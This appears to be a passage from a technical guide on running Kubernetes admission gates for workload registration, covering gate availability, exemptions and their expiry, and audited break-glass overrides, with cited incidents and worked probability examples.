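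An exclusion can also disappear. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2020-02-25* (2020) describes a cluster upgrade in which the system namespace had somehow lost the label telling OPA to ignore it. The first new control-plane machine came up normally, but on the second OPA blocked the networking component and other essential pods. Rolling back did not help because every new machine had the same problem. The team noticed the fault within four minutes but took more than nine hours to resolve it, and the cluster ran on a single working control-plane machine during the incident. A missing label has no visible effect until a pod has to start, so a team should monitor the label.

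### What a second copy adds

The obvious remedy for an unreliable gate is to run two copies and let either one answer. If each copy fails on 0.1% of launches and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

The pair is then 99.9999% available, and the platform has one affected launch every 50 days.

In practice the copies can fail together, as the two generator controllers in Google's London data centre did. Let *p* be the chance that one copy fails and *b* the share of its failures that hit every copy at once. The chance that two copies both fail is approximately

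*b* × *p* + ((1 − *b*) × *p*)²

With *p* at 0.1% and *b* at 10%, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a hundredth of that. Availability is therefore about 99.99%, which means two affected launches a day instead of one every 50 days. The table lists affected launches per day for other values, assuming a shared failure takes out every copy.

| Share of failures that hit every copy | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
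|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |

A third copy adds almost no protection here unless the copies share very few failures. Reducing the shared part of failures from 10% to 1% cuts the number of affected launches by about nine-tenths. These percentages are invented, and few teams will know their own, but a team can count how many of its past outages took down every copy.

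Placement is the easiest shared cause of failure to remove. In Noble's Kyverno case, the team had told Kubernetes to put the two copies on different machines, which is a weaker requirement than different failure domains. If a large cluster spreads its machines evenly over three zones and places the copies at random, two copies on different machines land in the same zone about a third of the time. According to Gatekeeper, two copies may also share a physical host, network switch, power supply or rack. Noble recommends running at least two copies of every webhook, even one whose application seems unimportant, in separate failure domains, with health probes and a limit on how many copies maintenance may remove at once.

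Separate zones do not protect against a fault in the software or in the data it reads. In June 2025, a bad policy entry crashed Google's Service Control in every region. According to ITPro, Google concluded that it should have put the new check behind a feature flag, which would have let engineers enable it region by region and catch the fault in staging. A gate's rules also need gradual rollout. If a new rule goes to one copy first and crashes it, the other copy keeps running, although for a while the two copies may return different results for the same request.

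Upgrades can remove the copies one after another. In another incident that Noble describes, a team replaced a quarter of a cluster's machines at a time. The first three new machines could not run any pods because calls to a webhook were failing. The cloud provider's health check tested only whether the machines were switched on, so the replacement continued until the whole cluster was down. An upgrade should wait until a new machine has started a pod before removing the next old machine.

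Copies of the gate also share the registry. If every copy has to query a registry that is available 99.9% of the time, the gate can be available at most 99.9% of the time, no matter how many copies there are. This is the strongest reason for the gate to keep its own copy of the registry.

### Moving the check out of the cluster, or into the API server

A webhook configuration can point to an address outside the cluster. The gate's pods then do not need the gate's own approval, which removes the circular dependency. The drawback, according to Noble, is that some other system has to keep the gate running, reachable and fast. The network path between the cluster and the gate can also fail. An organisation with several clusters may be tempted to run one outside gate for all of them, but an outage of that gate would then stop launches in every cluster.

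The other approach is to have no separate server. Kubernetes can evaluate rules inside the API server if they are written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions. This removes the risk of a webhook crashing or a network call to it timing out, and the Kubernetes project recommends CEL over webhooks wherever possible. However, CEL suits simple logic, and checks that call an outside service still need a webhook. A CEL rule can require every pod to carry a registry identifier in the right format, but it cannot check with the registry that the identifier is real, so an invented one in that format would pass.

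Even so, the simple CEL rule is useful alongside a webhook. An engineer who forgot to register a job usually has no identifier to put on the pod, and the rule rejects that pod even while the webhook is down. With the rule in place, a webhook that fails open would let through only pods with a false or outdated identifier. The rule can also block changes to the identifier after launch.

CEL rules and webhook configurations are normally objects stored in the cluster. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* explains that the API server therefore does not enforce a policy until somebody has created it and the server has loaded it, that a user with enough privileges can delete it, and that it may fail to load if the cluster's object store is damaged. To address this, version 1.36 has a feature that reads policies from files on the API server's own disk at startup, before the server handles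 any requests (Kubernetes, 2026). Noble's 2022 list of dropped ideas included a similar proposal from 2020. The new feature is still in alpha, so it is too early to depend on. Teams would have to keep the files identical on every control-plane machine, and on a managed service the customer may have no access to those disks. A policy that nobody can delete through the API is also harder to remove if it causes an outage.

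### Starting with Ignore and getting to Fail

Kubernetes recommends trying out new mutating webhooks with the failure policy set to Ignore. The team starts the webhook server first, then creates a configuration that initially covers only a test namespace. It watches that namespace for problems before adding others, and pauses the rollout if the webhook intercepts requests it should not. The steps do not include a switch to Fail, so a team that copies them for a registration gate has to add one.

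That switch is easy to forget because a gate on Ignore lets launches through when it fails, so nobody has a reason to complain and the team may conclude that the gate is reliable. The trial should therefore count unanswered calls, and the team should decide beforehand how many are acceptable. If the gate really failed on 0.1% of calls, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 calls would be about 5%, so 3,000 calls without a failure are fairly good evidence of a lower rate. A test namespace with 200 launches a day needs 15 days to reach 3,000 calls.

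That calculation again assumes independent failures. If the gate instead has one 43-minute outage a month, a 15-day trial has about an even chance of missing it. The team should cause outages deliberately, since waiting for rare ones is slow. It can switch the test namespace to Fail, then stop the webhook and disconnect the registry. On a disposable cluster, it can remove every machine and see whether the cluster recovers without help. The trial should also include a control-plane upgrade, because Jetstack's outage began during one, and any nightly shutdown, because Noble's test cluster failed after one.

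Once the gate has passed, the team can move namespaces to Fail one at a time, starting with those whose jobs can wait, by using two webhook entries, one for each policy. The list of namespaces still on Ignore shows how much work remains.

### Deciding before the launch

The remedies so far try to ensure that the launcher can get a decision at the moment of launch. The registry can also make that decision earlier, when a team registers a job. It then issues a token, a short, digitally signed record that identifies the job and gives an expiry time. The launcher holds the registry's public key, so it can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the registry. If the token is missing, expired or altered, the launcher refuses to start the job. A registry outage then blocks new registrations, but jobs that already have a valid token start as usual.

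Users must not be able to modify or bypass the launcher. If they can, the check belongs in the admission webhook, which can also verify the token locally but is still subject to its own outages.

A token keeps working until it expires, even if somebody withdraws the job's registration, so longer-lived tokens can leave permissions stale for longer. Suppose tokens last two hours and launchers renew them after one. Every token has at least an hour left when an outage begins, so a 43-minute outage blocks no registered job, but a job whose registration has been withdrawn could still start up to two hours after the withdrawal. With 30-minute tokens renewed after 15 minutes, this stale period falls to half an hour, but the same outage begins to block jobs after 15 minutes and blocks all of them after 30. A team that renews tokens halfway through their lifetime therefore has to accept a stale period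 twice as long as the outage it wants to survive.

Tokens help only with jobs registered before the outage. If each of the platform's agent jobs registers moments before it starts, a 43-minute outage still blocks all 600. A team could register a recurring job once and let its token cover every run, but the registry would then have one entry for many running copies, so an operator who wanted to stop one copy would have to find it some other way. Someone could also copy a reusable token and use it to start something that nobody registered.

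In *ZeroGate*, Wang (2026) tests a stricter design for AI agents in which each approval covers one exact action and works once. An approval service signs a pass for an action such as writing a particular file to a particular place. Just before the write, a local gate reconstructs the outgoing request and compares it with the pass. It also checks that the pass hasn't expired and checks in a local database that it hasn't been used. The gate marks the pass as used and saves a receipt in a single database transaction, then releases the request.

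Wang ran 4,800 writes to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, half with approval requested at the last moment and half with approval prepared in advance. All succeeded. With one request at a time, 95% of final steps finished within 25.0 milliseconds without preparation and within 11.4 milliseconds with it. With 32 at a time, preparation cut that figure from 334 to 9.8 milliseconds. But the average duration of the whole process rose from 53 milliseconds to 4.3 seconds with one request at a time, and from about half a second to two seconds with 32. Wang prepared an entire batch before starting any of it, so most of that time was waiting. Early approval therefore makes sense for work that would be waiting anyway, such as a job scheduled for the evening.

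Wang also ran ten controlled cases, once each. When eight processes presented the same pass at the same time, the gate accepted one. It refused an altered request, an expired pass and a bad signature. When a process crashed after the gate had accepted its pass but before the write, the pass stayed used, and the test program had to recover the saved request to finish the job. An earlier version of the gate read the clock before waiting for the database, so it could accept a pass that had expired in the queue. Wang moved the check to after the wait and repeated the tests. Other token checks are worth testing for the same mistake.

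None of the ten cases took the approval service offline, so the measurements do not test the claim that prepared passes survive such an outage, though it follows from the design. The gate also now depends on its local database and refuses everything if that database fails. Single use holds only within one database, so two regions with separate databases could each accept a copy of the same pass. Wang states that a disconnected gate cannot act on a withdrawal it has not received. It has to accept some staleness or refuse to act, unless a separate guarantee limits how out of date its information can be. The passes expired after five minutes, which kept that exposure short.

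Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle to local checks. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared checkpoint that inspects AI agents' actions before they take effect. In tests on 300 constructed cases, 99% of decisions made by explicit rules took less than a tenth of a millisecond, and 99% of those that also required searching an action's content for sensitive data took less than half a millisecond. These offline timings cover rule evaluation, without the signature check and disk write included in ZeroGate's figures, and they don't measure availability. For comparison, Chen and colleagues adapted another checker that sends each action to the language model GPT-4o, which took 1.2 seconds on average. A launch gate that waited for such a model would use 40% of a three-second timeout on an average request, and it would depend on the model being available.

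## Granting, limiting and ending exemptions

Extra copies and prepared tokens keep a gate answering requests, but they don't affect workloads that the gate never checks. On the example platform, an exemption that covers 1% of launches leaves 200 a day unchecked even when the gate works perfectly, ten times as many as failing open does.

A team can place an exemption in front of the gate or inside it. For an exemption in front, the team sets the webhook's configuration so that the API server doesn't call the webhook for certain requests. For an exemption inside, the webhook still receives every request, and it allows and logs each launch of a workload on its exemption list. It can also log the decision it would otherwise have made. An exemption inside works only while the gate is running, so components that have to start without the gate need an exemption in front.

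An exemption may leave little trace. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission*, the built-in check on pod security can refuse a pod, add a note to the audit log or warn the user, and an exempt request skips all three. The API server counts exempt requests, so operators can notice an increase, but they can't use the count to find the pods.

### What an exemption matches

The table sorts exemptions by what they match. The third column deserves the most attention in an audit, because everyone it describes can in effect grant the exemption.

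| Exemption matches | Why teams use it | Who can bring a workload under it | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespace | Keeps the gate away from the cluster's own components | Anyone who may create pods there or, if the rule goes by label, relabel a namespace | Every listed namespace exists, and the rule selects by name |
| Label or annotation on the workload | Excuses one workload without a change of policy | The workload's author | A second rule limits who may set it |
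| Image path | Admits software from a trusted supplier | Anyone who may launch the image or publish to the path | The image runs one known program |
| Identity | Lets system components work without delay | Anyone who holds the account, may impersonate it or can get it to create pods | The list contains no controller accounts |
| Kind of object | Spares the gate requests it has no rule for | Anyone who may create an unlisted kind that starts programs | The team reviews the list after each upgrade |
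| Size threshold | Spares the gate many small jobs | Anyone who can divide a large job | The limit applies to an owner's total |

Exemptions based on size, including those for smaller AI models, need a limit per owner because an owner can do the work of an hour-long job by running six ten-minute jobs in a row.

### Labels that the author sets

The Kubernetes objectSelector setting lets a webhook select requests by the labels on the object itself. The Kubernetes documentation advises using it only for opt-in webhooks, because users can skip the webhook by setting labels. An opt-in webhook might, for example, add an optional helper container. A registration gate can't be opt-in, because it exists to catch workloads whose authors forgot to register them or didn't want to.

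If the platform team holds the list of exemptions, a workload's author must request one and someone else must approve it. If a label grants the exemption, authors can exempt their own workloads. The policy doesn't change when another workload starts using the label, so a reviewer can't tell from the policy how many workloads are exempt. Engineers also often create a new job by copying an old job's configuration file, which copies the label too.

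A team that wants the convenience of exempting workloads by label can add a rule that rejects the label unless the workload's namespace or the requester's account is on a list the platform team holds. The API server can evaluate this rule itself, in CEL, because the request contains all the necessary information. The rule matters most when a workload is created, because the label its author sets then determines on its own whether the API server calls the webhook. On an update, the API server compares the selector with both the old and new versions of the object and calls the webhook if either matches, so adding the exempting label to an existing pod does not avoid the check.

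### Accounts that create pods for other people

Exempting an account can cover far fewer or far more workloads than a reader of the exemption list would expect. Most pods come from a controller, a program that creates them from a template. A user submits the template, but the controller's account then requests the pod.

An exemption for the user therefore covers only pods that the user creates directly. An exemption for the controller's account covers everyone allowed to submit that kind of template, and the Kubernetes documentation generally advises against granting one. The Kubernetes pod security check also matches impersonated usernames, so a reviewer has to account for anyone allowed to impersonate an exempt user.

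Match conditions allow finer distinctions. *KEP-3716*, the Kubernetes design document for them, says that teams could already exempt system objects by namespace or label, but not the requests that system components make about other people's objects. Its example exempts requests from the kubelet, the agent that runs the pods on each machine, so that routine status updates do not go to the webhook. A registration gate that checks only new pods would gain little from that exemption and would miss the tracking copies of static pods, which the kubelet creates.

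A match condition can also exempt anyone who holds a particular permission. The exempt people are then listed in the cluster's access-control settings, so a reviewer who reads only the webhook's configuration won't see who they are.

### Namespaces, images and kinds of object

Long lists of exempt namespaces often come with a product. The *Sample PodSecurityConfiguration* for Rancher, a tool that manages Kubernetes clusters, exempts namespaces that Rancher needs to run under a restricted pod security policy. It leaves the lists of exempt users and runtime classes empty. A team that copies such a list should remove the names it does not use, because anyone allowed to create namespaces could use one of those names to create an exempt namespace. The team should also not reuse the list for a registration gate, because a component that needs unusual privileges can still have an owner and a registry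 entry.

When a webhook selects namespaces by an ordinary label, anyone allowed to edit namespace labels can also extend the exemption. In one of Kubernetes' examples, the webhook skips any namespace whose "runlevel" label is 0 or 1. Other examples use a label that Kubernetes itself sets to the namespace's name. This also avoids the kind of accident the UK Ministry of Justice had, when its system namespace lost the label that exempted it.

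Exemptions based on image paths suit a gate that checks where software came from. They suit a registration gate less well, because an image containing a general-purpose programming language can run any script somebody gives it, and an exemption for that image covers all of those scripts.

A gate that matches pods misses work that starts as another kind of object, such as a custom object whose controller creates a virtual machine outside the cluster. A gate that matches higher-level objects can stop matching some of them after an upgrade. Kubernetes treats two versions of an object as equivalent only while the API server serves both. Kubernetes 1.16 removed an old version of the Deployment, a common template for long-running services. A webhook whose rule named only that version then stopped intercepting Deployments, even though no one had decided to exempt them.

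### Where the API server never calls the gate

A gate cannot control some workloads, mainly static pods, even if nobody has exempted them. The kubelet on one machine starts each static pod and restarts it if it fails. It can do this before the API server is available, so static pods are suitable for running the API server itself.

Kubernetes' *Static Pods* explains that deleting a static pod's tracking copy, called a mirror pod, does not remove the static pod, and the kubelet creates the copy again. A registry entry that lists deletion through the API server as the way to stop a static pod is therefore wrong, and operators may discover the error only when carrying out a stop order. The entry has to include instructions for stopping the pod on its machine. A registration gate should let mirror pods through and record them, because refusing a mirror pod would leave the static pod running and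 make it harder to see.

A rule from the US military's security configuration guides, reproduced by Stigaview, says that static pods are meant for components such as the API server and the scheduler, and that ordinary workloads should go through the API server. It tells reviewers to check each worker machine for the setting that names the static pod directory. If the setting is in neither the kubelet's configuration nor its startup arguments, the machine does not support static pods. If it is present, the reviewer should find out which people and containers can write to the directory. Teams that use static pods to run one copy of a program on every machine should normally use a DaemonSet instead, which does the same thing through the API server, so the gate checks it.

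The gate's own namespace usually has to be exempt, as Kubernetes recommends, so that the gate can restart. The exemption applies to everything in that namespace, including any other platform tools and whatever their maintainers add later, so the gate should have a namespace to itself. The exemption need only be from the webhook, because the gate's own pods can still carry a registry identifier and pass the CEL rule that requires one.

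The API server also does not call webhooks about changes to webhook configurations. If it did, a faulty webhook could refuse its own removal. Gatekeeper's emergency procedure depends on this, since an administrator must always be able to delete the configuration. But it also means that a user with enough privileges can delete or narrow the registration gate, and no other webhook can prevent it. (Since version 1.37, webhooks by default also no longer receive six kinds of request that ask who a user is or what the user may do. None of these starts a workload, so a registration gate loses nothing.)

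### What loading the rules from files closes

The Kubernetes feature that reads admission rules from the API server's disk moved from alpha to beta in version 1.37, released in August (Kubernetes, 2026). Its design document, *KEP-5793*, calls for the feature to be on by default in beta, although it does nothing until an administrator supplies the files.

Keeping admission rules on disk closes the gap at startup before the rules would otherwise exist, which can be long when a team restores a cluster from a backup. It also lets a rule cover changes to webhook configurations. In an example from Kubernetes, a rule on disk refuses requests to change or delete any admission rule with a "protected" label. It checks the object as it was before the request, so it also refuses requests to remove the label first.

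Rules on disk can't refer to objects in the cluster. A webhook loaded from disk needs its own web address, because the cluster's internal network may not be available at startup. A team whose gate runs inside the cluster could instead put two CEL rules on disk, one that requires a registry identifier on every pod and one that protects the webhook's configuration. The first rule can't read a list of exemptions from the cluster, so the team has to write them into the file. This is an advantage here, because nobody can then add an exemption through the API server.

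Removing an exemption from a file can fail without anyone noticing. According to Kubernetes, the API server checks an edited file before using it, and logs any error and keeps the previous version. A typing mistake in the edit therefore leaves the old exemption in force, whereas the same mistake at startup would keep the server from running. Each API server also reads its own files. If a team removes an exemption from two of three servers and requests go to all three equally often, an unregistered job has a one-in-three chance of getting through on each attempt, and an 87% chance within five attempts. Kubernetes publishes a fingerprint of the files each server has loaded, and an alert should go off when the fingerprints differ.

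Jetstack ended its outage by deleting the webhook's configuration. A rule on disk that protects this configuration could also have blocked that deletion, so a team should practise removing the rule before relying on it.

A reviewer can check the places outside the gate by asking for the following evidence.

| Outside the gate | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Static pods | A list of machines that support them, who can write to the directory, and how to stop each static pod |
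| System namespaces | The people and programs that may create pods there, and a registry entry for each component |
| The gate's own namespace | A list of its pods, which should contain only the gate |
| Webhook configurations | The accounts that may change them, and a log of past changes |
| Rules loaded from files | The files themselves, since the API server does not list them, and matching fingerprints from every server |
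| Workloads older than the gate | The result of a reconciliation after the gate went live |

### Granting an exemption

Suppose the installer for a supplier's monitoring program can't attach a registry identifier to the program's pods. The gate refuses the pods, and the team that needs the program asks for an exemption. Someone outside that team should decide whether to grant it. The proposed procedure below is based on the weaknesses described above.

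1. Choose the narrowest match. Here that is the supplier's image in one namespace, with both parts required. Match conditions make this easy to get wrong because the API server calls the webhook only if every condition is true. If somebody writes one condition that excludes the image and another that excludes the namespace, the exemption covers everything that matches either one. Suppose 800 of the platform's daily launches use the image, 1,000 are in the namespace and 50 are both. Two separate conditions exempt 1,750 launches a day, while a single condition that excludes only the combination exempts 50.
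2. Name an owner. This should be a person with a deputy, because a team name survives reorganisations in which everyone who knew about the exemption has left. If neither person works there any more, the exemption should end.
3. Write down the reason and what would make it go away. "The installer cannot attach an identifier, and the supplier plans to fix this in its next version" gives a later reviewer something to check. "Needed for monitoring" will be true for as long as the company has computers.
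4. Set an expiry date. The gate should compare the date with the clock at each launch, so that the exemption ends even if nobody does anything.
5. Add a substitute check. The team could compare the running monitoring pods with the expected number every hour and set a limit on how many may run in the namespace.
6. Register the workload anyway. Somebody can enter the program in the registry by hand, with its owner and the way to stop it. The exemption then waives the check at launch but not the entry, and operators can still find the program when they have to shut it down.

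Requiring a registry entry removes most of the danger, and many exempt workloads can meet that requirement. For example, a system component that has to start while the gate is down can have an entry from the day it is installed. If a requester says that a workload can't have an entry, the approver should find out how anyone would stop the workload.

An exemption's expiry can also cause an outage weeks later, when the owner sees no recent change to explain it. The gate acts only at launch, so pods that started under the exemption keep running after it ends. If a machine later fails, the platform tries to replace its pods and the gate rejects them. Before the exemption expires, the platform should warn the owner and start one test copy without the exemption. When it ends, reconciliation should register or stop whatever is still running under it.

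### How three tools record exemptions

The tools that teams use for admission checks differ in where they keep exemptions and in what makes an exemption end.

Google's Binary Authorization controls which container images may run, and keeps exempt image paths in the same policy file as its other rules. By default the policy allows every image. Google Cloud's *Update a Binary Authorization policy* shows an administrator how to change the default rule to refuse all images and add one sample image to the exempt list. The entry is a path, with no field for an owner, a reason or a date. An organisation could record those details in a reviewed copy of the file, but it would need a separate process to delete the entry on time. The path in the example ends in a version tag, and in many image stores anyone with permission to publish can point an existing tag at different content.

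Kyverno keeps each exemption in a separate object, called a PolicyException, which exempts particular resources from a particular rule. According to Kyverno's *Policy Exceptions*, this suits organisations in which one team writes the policies and another submits workloads, and cases where a team accepts a known risk once. Separate objects are easy to list and count, and an administrator can set permissions for them. But a PolicyException belongs to a namespace, so teams that can create them in their own namespaces can exempt themselves, much as they could with a label. Version 1.9, which introduced the feature, had a setting that restricts exceptions to a chosen namespace, and a reviewer should check that it is set.

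Zoller (2023), describing Kyverno 1.9, says that a team should remove an exception once the underlying problem is solved. A cleanup policy, also a feature of that version, can do this by deleting selected objects on a schedule, and a Kyverno rule can generate the policy automatically. If the cleanup stops working, however, the exception stays in force. A gate that checks the expiry date at each launch avoids this problem, since an expired exemption has no effect even if nobody deletes it.

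| Tool | What an exemption matches | Where the exemption is kept | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Binary Authorization | Image path | In the policy file | Somebody edits the file |
| Kyverno 1.9 | Chosen resources and a chosen rule | In a separate object | Somebody deletes it, or a cleanup policy does |
| Kubernetes' pod security check | Username, runtime class or namespace | In the API server's configuration | Somebody edits the configuration |

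None of these arrangements requires the person who wants an exemption to explain after three months why they still need it. A team that wants this has to build it around the tool, for example by generating the tool's list every day from the unexpired entries in a register of exemptions. The list is only as current as the last successful run, so the team also needs an alert for failed runs.

### How long the list gets

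If a platform team grants five exemptions a month without expiry dates, it will have 60 after one year and 300 after five. Kubernetes allows 64 match conditions per webhook, so if each exemption uses one, the team will reach the limit in the thirteenth month.

Now suppose that every exemption expires after 90 days, or about three months, and that owners renew 30% of those that expire. The team has 15 exemptions in their first three months, 30% of 15 in their second three months, and so on. The total settles at

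15 × (1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + …) = 15 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 21

The list is within one of that figure after nine months. The result depends heavily on the renewal rate.

| Share renewed at each expiry | Exemptions after one year | Where the list settles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 |
| 30% | 21 | 21 |
| 50% | 28 | 30 |
| 70% | 38 | 50 |
| 90% | 52 | 150 |
| All | 60 | It keeps growing |

If owners can renew with one click, the rate may approach those in the bottom rows, and the expiry date then has little effect. Renewal should require a new reason and approval from someone outside the team, and an exemption should lapse if nobody replies to the reminder.

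A shorter exemption period removes unneeded exemptions sooner but takes more work. Suppose owners renew only the exemptions they still need, and each need is equally likely to end in any month. A 30% renewal rate at 90 days then means the average need lasts about two and a half months. At any time, about 12 of the 21 exemptions are needed and 9 are not. With a 30-day period, the list settles at about 15 exemptions, of which fewer than 3 are unneeded, but the team has to make about 15 renewal decisions a month instead of 7. The extra work may be justified for an exemption that covers a whole namespace, but probably isn't for one that covers a single registered program.

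The count of exemptions doesn't show how many launches each one covers, which could be two a day or two thousand. A team should therefore list the number of launches next to each exemption and make the ones that cover the most expire sooner.

### Testing whether an exemption is still needed

The 30% renewal rate is invented, and the real rate at which reasons for exemptions stop applying will vary between organisations. Software developers have a similar problem with static analysis tools, which look for likely bugs in code without running it. These tools raise false alarms, which developers can suppress with notes in the code or configuration files. *Quieting the Static* (2023) says that studies evaluating the tools had overlooked these suppressions, and explores why developers use them. A developer's reason for adding a suppression does not show how long it stays useful, so the paper is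 weak evidence about how quickly exemptions go stale.

The comparison does suggest a way to measure staleness. A developer can delete a suppression, run the tool again and see whether a warning appears. If none does, the suppression no longer had any effect. If an exemption is applied inside a registration gate, the gate can run the same test without refusing any launches. For each exempt launch, it looks up the registry entry as usual, logs whether the workload would have passed, and then allows the launch. Suppose an exemption covers ten launches a day, and all 300 launches over 30 days would have passed. If the true failure rate were 1%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so the exemption is probably unnecessary.

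An exemption that nothing has used for months is another candidate for removal, although it may belong to a job that runs only at the end of the financial year. The owner should know whether it is still needed. If the owner doesn't, the team can let the exemption expire and keep its details, so that granting it again takes minutes.

A stale exemption for a namespace or an account does more harm than a stale suppression in one respect, because it covers whatever people launch there next, including workloads nobody had thought of when the exemption was approved. A suppression covers a fixed piece of code and matters again only when somebody changes the code or the tool.

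## Building an emergency override

Exemptions only help with needs that somebody foresaw. In an emergency, an engineer may have to start a workload that no exemption covers and have no time to apply for one. A break-glass override lets the engineer start the workload anyway, and should leave enough of a record for others to check the decision.

### What the NIST control leaves open

SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US government systems published by the standards institute NIST, includes an emergency override. It is listed as AC-3(10), an enhancement to the control on access enforcement. Under the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(10) Audited Override Of Access Control Mechanisms*, organisations are to "employ an audited override of automated access control mechanisms" and define the conditions for using it and the roles that may do so. The guidance gives a threat to human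 life and an event that threatens critical missions or business functions as examples of suitable conditions.

According to CSF Tools' *AC-3*, the previous revision required organisations to define only the conditions for using an override. A policy based on that revision may therefore leave out who can use the override.

"In an emergency" is too loose a condition, because the person deciding whether it applies is under pressure. The example platform could instead require both of two conditions. The first is that the gate has not responded for five minutes or is rejecting a workload it should admit. The second is that waiting would prolong an outage for customers or block a repair. The override could be assigned to the platform engineers on call.

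AC-3(10) specifies an audit but no time limit or second approver. NIST covers both in other controls, which an organisation has to add. An older version of the guidance, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-03 Access Enforcement*, describes the override as "controlled, audited, and manual". Manual operation matters for an execution gate because if a launcher automatically adds the break-glass mark whenever the gate refuses a job, the gate no longer stops anything.

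### Three overrides at Google

Google's Binary Authorization, the image check described earlier, has an override for emergency fixes that cannot go through the usual build and release process. On GKE, a user triggers it by adding a break-glass label to the pod. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* demonstrates this with a policy that blocks every image. The first attempt to create the pod fails, but the same image starts after the user adds the label.

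Google's audit log records an event every time someone uses the override label, even if the image would have passed, which reveals people who add the label out of habit. If the log covered only images that broke the policy, nobody would notice the habit until the label let through something the gate would have refused. But an event does not show whether the user needed the override. A registration gate that is still working can record this by looking up the workload anyway and logging the decision it would have made.

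Users have to remove the label by hand when the emergency is over. If it stays in a template, every pod a controller later creates from that template also gets the override. An older annotation that does the same thing still works, so a reviewer should check templates for both.

The GKE label does not include a reason, but Cloud Run, Google's service for running containers without managing a cluster, requires one. When Binary Authorization blocks an image there, the console shows an error with a Breakglass button, and the user must enter a justification before confirming. In the API, setting the justification also turns on the override, so a program cannot use the override without one. People can still just type "urgent", but an incident number is more useful because somebody can look it up. Putting the button beside the error saves time in an outage, but it also makes the override the quickest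 response to any refusal.

Google uses a stricter version in its own data centres. *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a check called BAB for jobs that run on Borg, the company's internal cluster system. Before Borg starts a job, its central controller uses BAB to check whether the job's code and configuration meet the policy for that service. The policy normally requires that the code has been reviewed and that Google can trace the program back to its source.

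In an emergency, a developer can override BAB with a flag but must submit a justification. BAB then logs details of the job, including the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the code. The snapshot lets a reviewer inspect the code that ran, even if the developer has since changed it. BAB also notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service's identity.

BAB also checks running jobs at least once a day and notifies the service's owners if a job does not meet the current policy. This includes jobs started with the emergency flag, so an owner who misses the first notification should get another. The owners still have to act on it, because these checks do not stop jobs.

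| Override | How the user invokes it | Reason required | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Authorization on GKE | Label on the pod | No | An event in the audit log, which can trigger an alert |
| Binary Authorization on Cloud Run | Button or command, for one service | Yes | An event in the audit log |
| BAB on Borg | Emergency flag on the job | Yes | A log entry with a code snapshot, notices to two teams and later checks |

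Google intends the Borg override only as a last resort. Its description is good evidence of the design but weak evidence of how people behave with it, because it gives no figures on how often developers use the flag.

### Keeping the override available when the gate is down

The Borg override also serves as a backup if BAB fails. A registration gate needs the same protection, but a label that only the webhook reads does not provide it, because when the webhook is down and its failurePolicy is Fail, the API server rejects the pod whether or not it has the label.

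The API server therefore has to recognise the override without calling the webhook. A match condition, which the team has to set up in advance, can make it skip the webhook if the pod has the break-glass label and the request comes from an account reserved for emergencies. Both tests belong in a single condition, as they do for an exemption.

This arrangement covers only pods that the emergency account creates directly. If somebody leaves the label in a template, the pods made from it still go to the webhook because a controller's account creates them. But Kubernetes will not replace an override pod when its machine fails, so somebody has to watch it.

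The gate has no record of these launches, so the record has to come from the API server's audit log and the tool the engineer uses.

### Deleting the webhook configuration

Jetstack's engineers ended their outage with a much cruder override: they deleted the webhook's configuration, which is also Gatekeeper's official emergency procedure. According to Open Policy Agent's *Emergency Recovery*, this removes all of Gatekeeper's admission checks. They return when somebody redeploys the configuration.

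Deleting the webhook's configuration removes its check for every workload. On the example platform, about 833 jobs an hour would start without that check. If an engineer deletes the configuration at 6pm on a Friday and nobody restores it until 9am on Monday, 52,500 jobs start without it. If launchers register jobs first and 2% of launches lack an entry, 1,050 of those jobs are unregistered. The CEL rule described earlier would still refuse pods with no identifier, because it does not depend on the webhook's configuration.

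An administrator should try smaller changes before deleting the webhook configuration. If the gate is not responding, switching its failure policy from Fail to Ignore lets launches through unchecked until the gate recovers. If the gate is wrongly rejecting pods in one namespace, the administrator can exclude that namespace. Neither change will help if calls to a hanging webhook are causing the trouble, so administrators must still be able to delete the configuration.

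Some products automatically restore a deleted webhook configuration, which can get in the way during an emergency. Gatekeeper's documentation warns that an operator, a program that maintains other software, may interfere with recovery if it keeps the webhook in place. SUSE's *Emergency disable* tells administrators to stop the admission controller's management program before deleting its webhook configurations, so someone has to remember to restart that program afterwards.

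HPE's *Troubleshooting OPA Gatekeeper* tells administrators to save the webhook's definition to a file before deleting it, so that it is easier to restore. Kong's *How to temporarily disable KIC Admission Controller* gives the same advice for a different webhook and adds that deletion fully disables validation only if no other webhook matches the same requests. A team that deletes the wrong webhook may remove a check without fixing the outage.

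A timer outside the cluster can alert the team every 15 minutes until someone restores the configuration. Restoring it automatically is riskier, because a gate that is still broken would block launches again. One compromise is to restore it with the failure policy set to Ignore, then switch to Fail once the gate has responded correctly for a while.

A gate can be off even when its configuration is still in place. According to Red Hat's *Disabling admission controller enforcement*, disabling the admission controller in Red Hat's cluster security product leaves the configuration in place, but the controller accepts every request. The only reliable way to check that a gate is on is to submit a pod that it should refuse.

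### One person or two

Requiring two people means that neither a stolen account nor one determined insider can use the override alone. NIST lists dual authorization as a separate enhancement, AC-3(2), so an organisation can combine it with the override. The argument against it is delay. If the only approver answers within ten minutes 90% of the time, one emergency in ten has to wait longer. With three approvers who answer independently, the chance that none does is

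0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one emergency in a thousand. They may not be independent, though, because all three could be asleep in the same time zone, or the paging system could be part of the outage.

The second person can also review the override afterwards. One engineer starts the workload, and a colleague has an hour to confirm or refuse it. This avoids delaying an honest engineer, but it gives a malicious one up to an hour, which may be enough to do serious damage.

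It seems best to base the number of approvers on how many workloads the override affects. One person could be enough for a single registered workload, with confirmation within an hour. Removing the gate for everyone should require approval from two people beforehand. The second person should approve the whole attempt rather than each command. Jetstack's engineers had to delete the configuration while the API server was briefly working, and they could have missed that chance if each command had needed approval.

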